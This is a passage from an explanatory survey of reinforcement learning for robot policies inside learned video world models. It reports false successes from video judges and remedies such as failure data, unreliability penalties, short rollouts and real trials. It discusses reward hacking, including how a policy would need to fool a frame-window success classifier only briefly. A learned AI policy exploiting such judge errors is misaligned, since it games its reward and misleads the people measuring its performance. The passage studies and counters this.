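Xu and colleagues also compared an automatic judge with people. The judge checked whether each generated ending was closer to a recorded success or a recorded failure. For 15 action sequences that had failed on the real arm, the judge classed 13 of one model's videos as successes. Three people who didn't know which model had made the videos classed only eight as successes by majority vote. So most of the judge's false successes came from videos that wrongly showed the task succeeding, and the rest came from the judge misclassifying the video.

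Zhu and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score above 0.95, where 1 would mean no false successes and no missed ones. They conclude that it effectively limits reward hacking. But it checks every run of eight consecutive frames and accepts the whole episode if any one run looks like a success, so a policy needs to fool it only briefly. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false success, an episode with 200 checks would have an 18% chance of at least one. Neighbouring checks overlap, so the real figure would be lower.

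These cases are evidence that models and judges overrate actions, but not that a policy learns to seek out the errors. Showing that would require tracking the policy's success both in the model and in the real world throughout training.

### Showing the model failures

The most direct remedy is to train the video model on failed attempts. Demonstrations contain few failures, so Zhu and colleagues recorded their own policy's attempts. Xu and colleagues started from successful demonstrations and changed the actions partway through, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. They ran each altered sequence to see whether it still worked, then trained the model on the failures and successes.

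The table compares two sources of failures, with the number of failures and the amount of training held equal. Values range from 0 to 1.

| Extra training data | Failures rated above 0.5 | Average value of failures | Average value of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 |
| New failures by a policy | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 |
| Altered demonstrations that failed | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 |

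Training on the policy's failures mostly made the model predict worse outcomes in all cases. The altered demonstrations taught it to distinguish failures from successes, perhaps because each one matches a successful sequence up to the point of the change.

With longer training and more altered demonstrations, four separately trained models rated 30% to 43% of failures above 0.5. In one of them, the share of successes wrongly rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On the real arm, the automatic judge classed the generated videos of 10 out of 30 failed sequences as successes, down from 27. Xu and colleagues did not find that these changes improved control. On one set of simulated tasks, the robot's success rate was 96.6% after the repair and 96.8% after ordinary further training. On another set, the repair sometimes made the robot worse. The robot opened a drawer in 28 of 30 trials before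 the repair, 17 after one version of it, and 25 after another. Using the repaired model to choose among several actions gave no clear benefit.

### Checking the motion and shortening the rollout

Another remedy is to make the video follow the commanded movement more closely. Zhou and colleagues calculate where each command should place the gripper, draw its position and angle from each camera's viewpoint, and give these drawings to the video model. The goal-image planners' round-trip check goes in the other direction and infers the actions from the predicted states.

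Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a separate network to estimate how unreliable a stretch of video is, given the actions that should have produced it. It learns from comparisons between generated and real footage, including how objects move. The program then reduces the reward:

R̂ = (1 − αH)R,

where H is the estimated unreliability from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A success with H = 0.6 earns 0.82 if α is 0.3, and 0.4 if α is 1. Average success in simulation rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a simplified version of an earlier method called WoVR. On a real robot it rose from 27 trials out of 40 to 32, and WoVR reached 29. The best α differed between groups of tasks.

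The penalty has no effect when only one rollout in a group earns any reward, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A lone false success in a group of failures therefore gets the same score as a real one.

Short rollouts leave less time for drift. Packing the phone takes about 700 control steps in four stages. Zhou and colleagues tried starting rollouts from recorded images at the beginning of each stage. The table shows the number of complete successes in 20 real trials.

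| Training in generated video | Successes |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Whole task, one reward at the end | 10 |
| Whole task, a reward for each stage | 11 |
| Single stages, practised as often as the policy normally reaches them | 4 |
| Single stages, practised equally often | 15 |

Starting from recorded images brought the predicted completion rates closer to the real ones. But short rollouts helped only when the policy practised every stage equally. Otherwise it had too little practice at the last stage, closing the lid, and succeeded in only 4 of the 18 trials that reached that stage.

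*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes combining short rollouts with a limit on how far the policy can move from its original behaviour, as Dreamer 4 does. Zhu and colleagues removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original behaviour, to save memory and encourage new behaviour. Their policy learned to lift and realign a block that had caught on the peg, which the demonstrations never showed and a strict limit might have prevented.

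### Going back to the robot

As the policy changes, its actions become less like those in the video model's training data. *WoVR* (2026) therefore pauses the policy's training to record a limited number of real trials, then retrains the video model on the old and new recordings together. This is a version of the loop that Ha and Schmidhuber proposed for harder games, and *World-VLA-Loop* uses a similar cycle. When Zhu and colleagues repeated their own cycle with 128 new attempts each time, success on a block-stacking task kept improving.

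Real trials can also show whether the simulated success rate has become inflated, but a small number of trials will detect only large gaps. With 20 trials and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so a ten-point overestimate by the simulator could easily go undetected.
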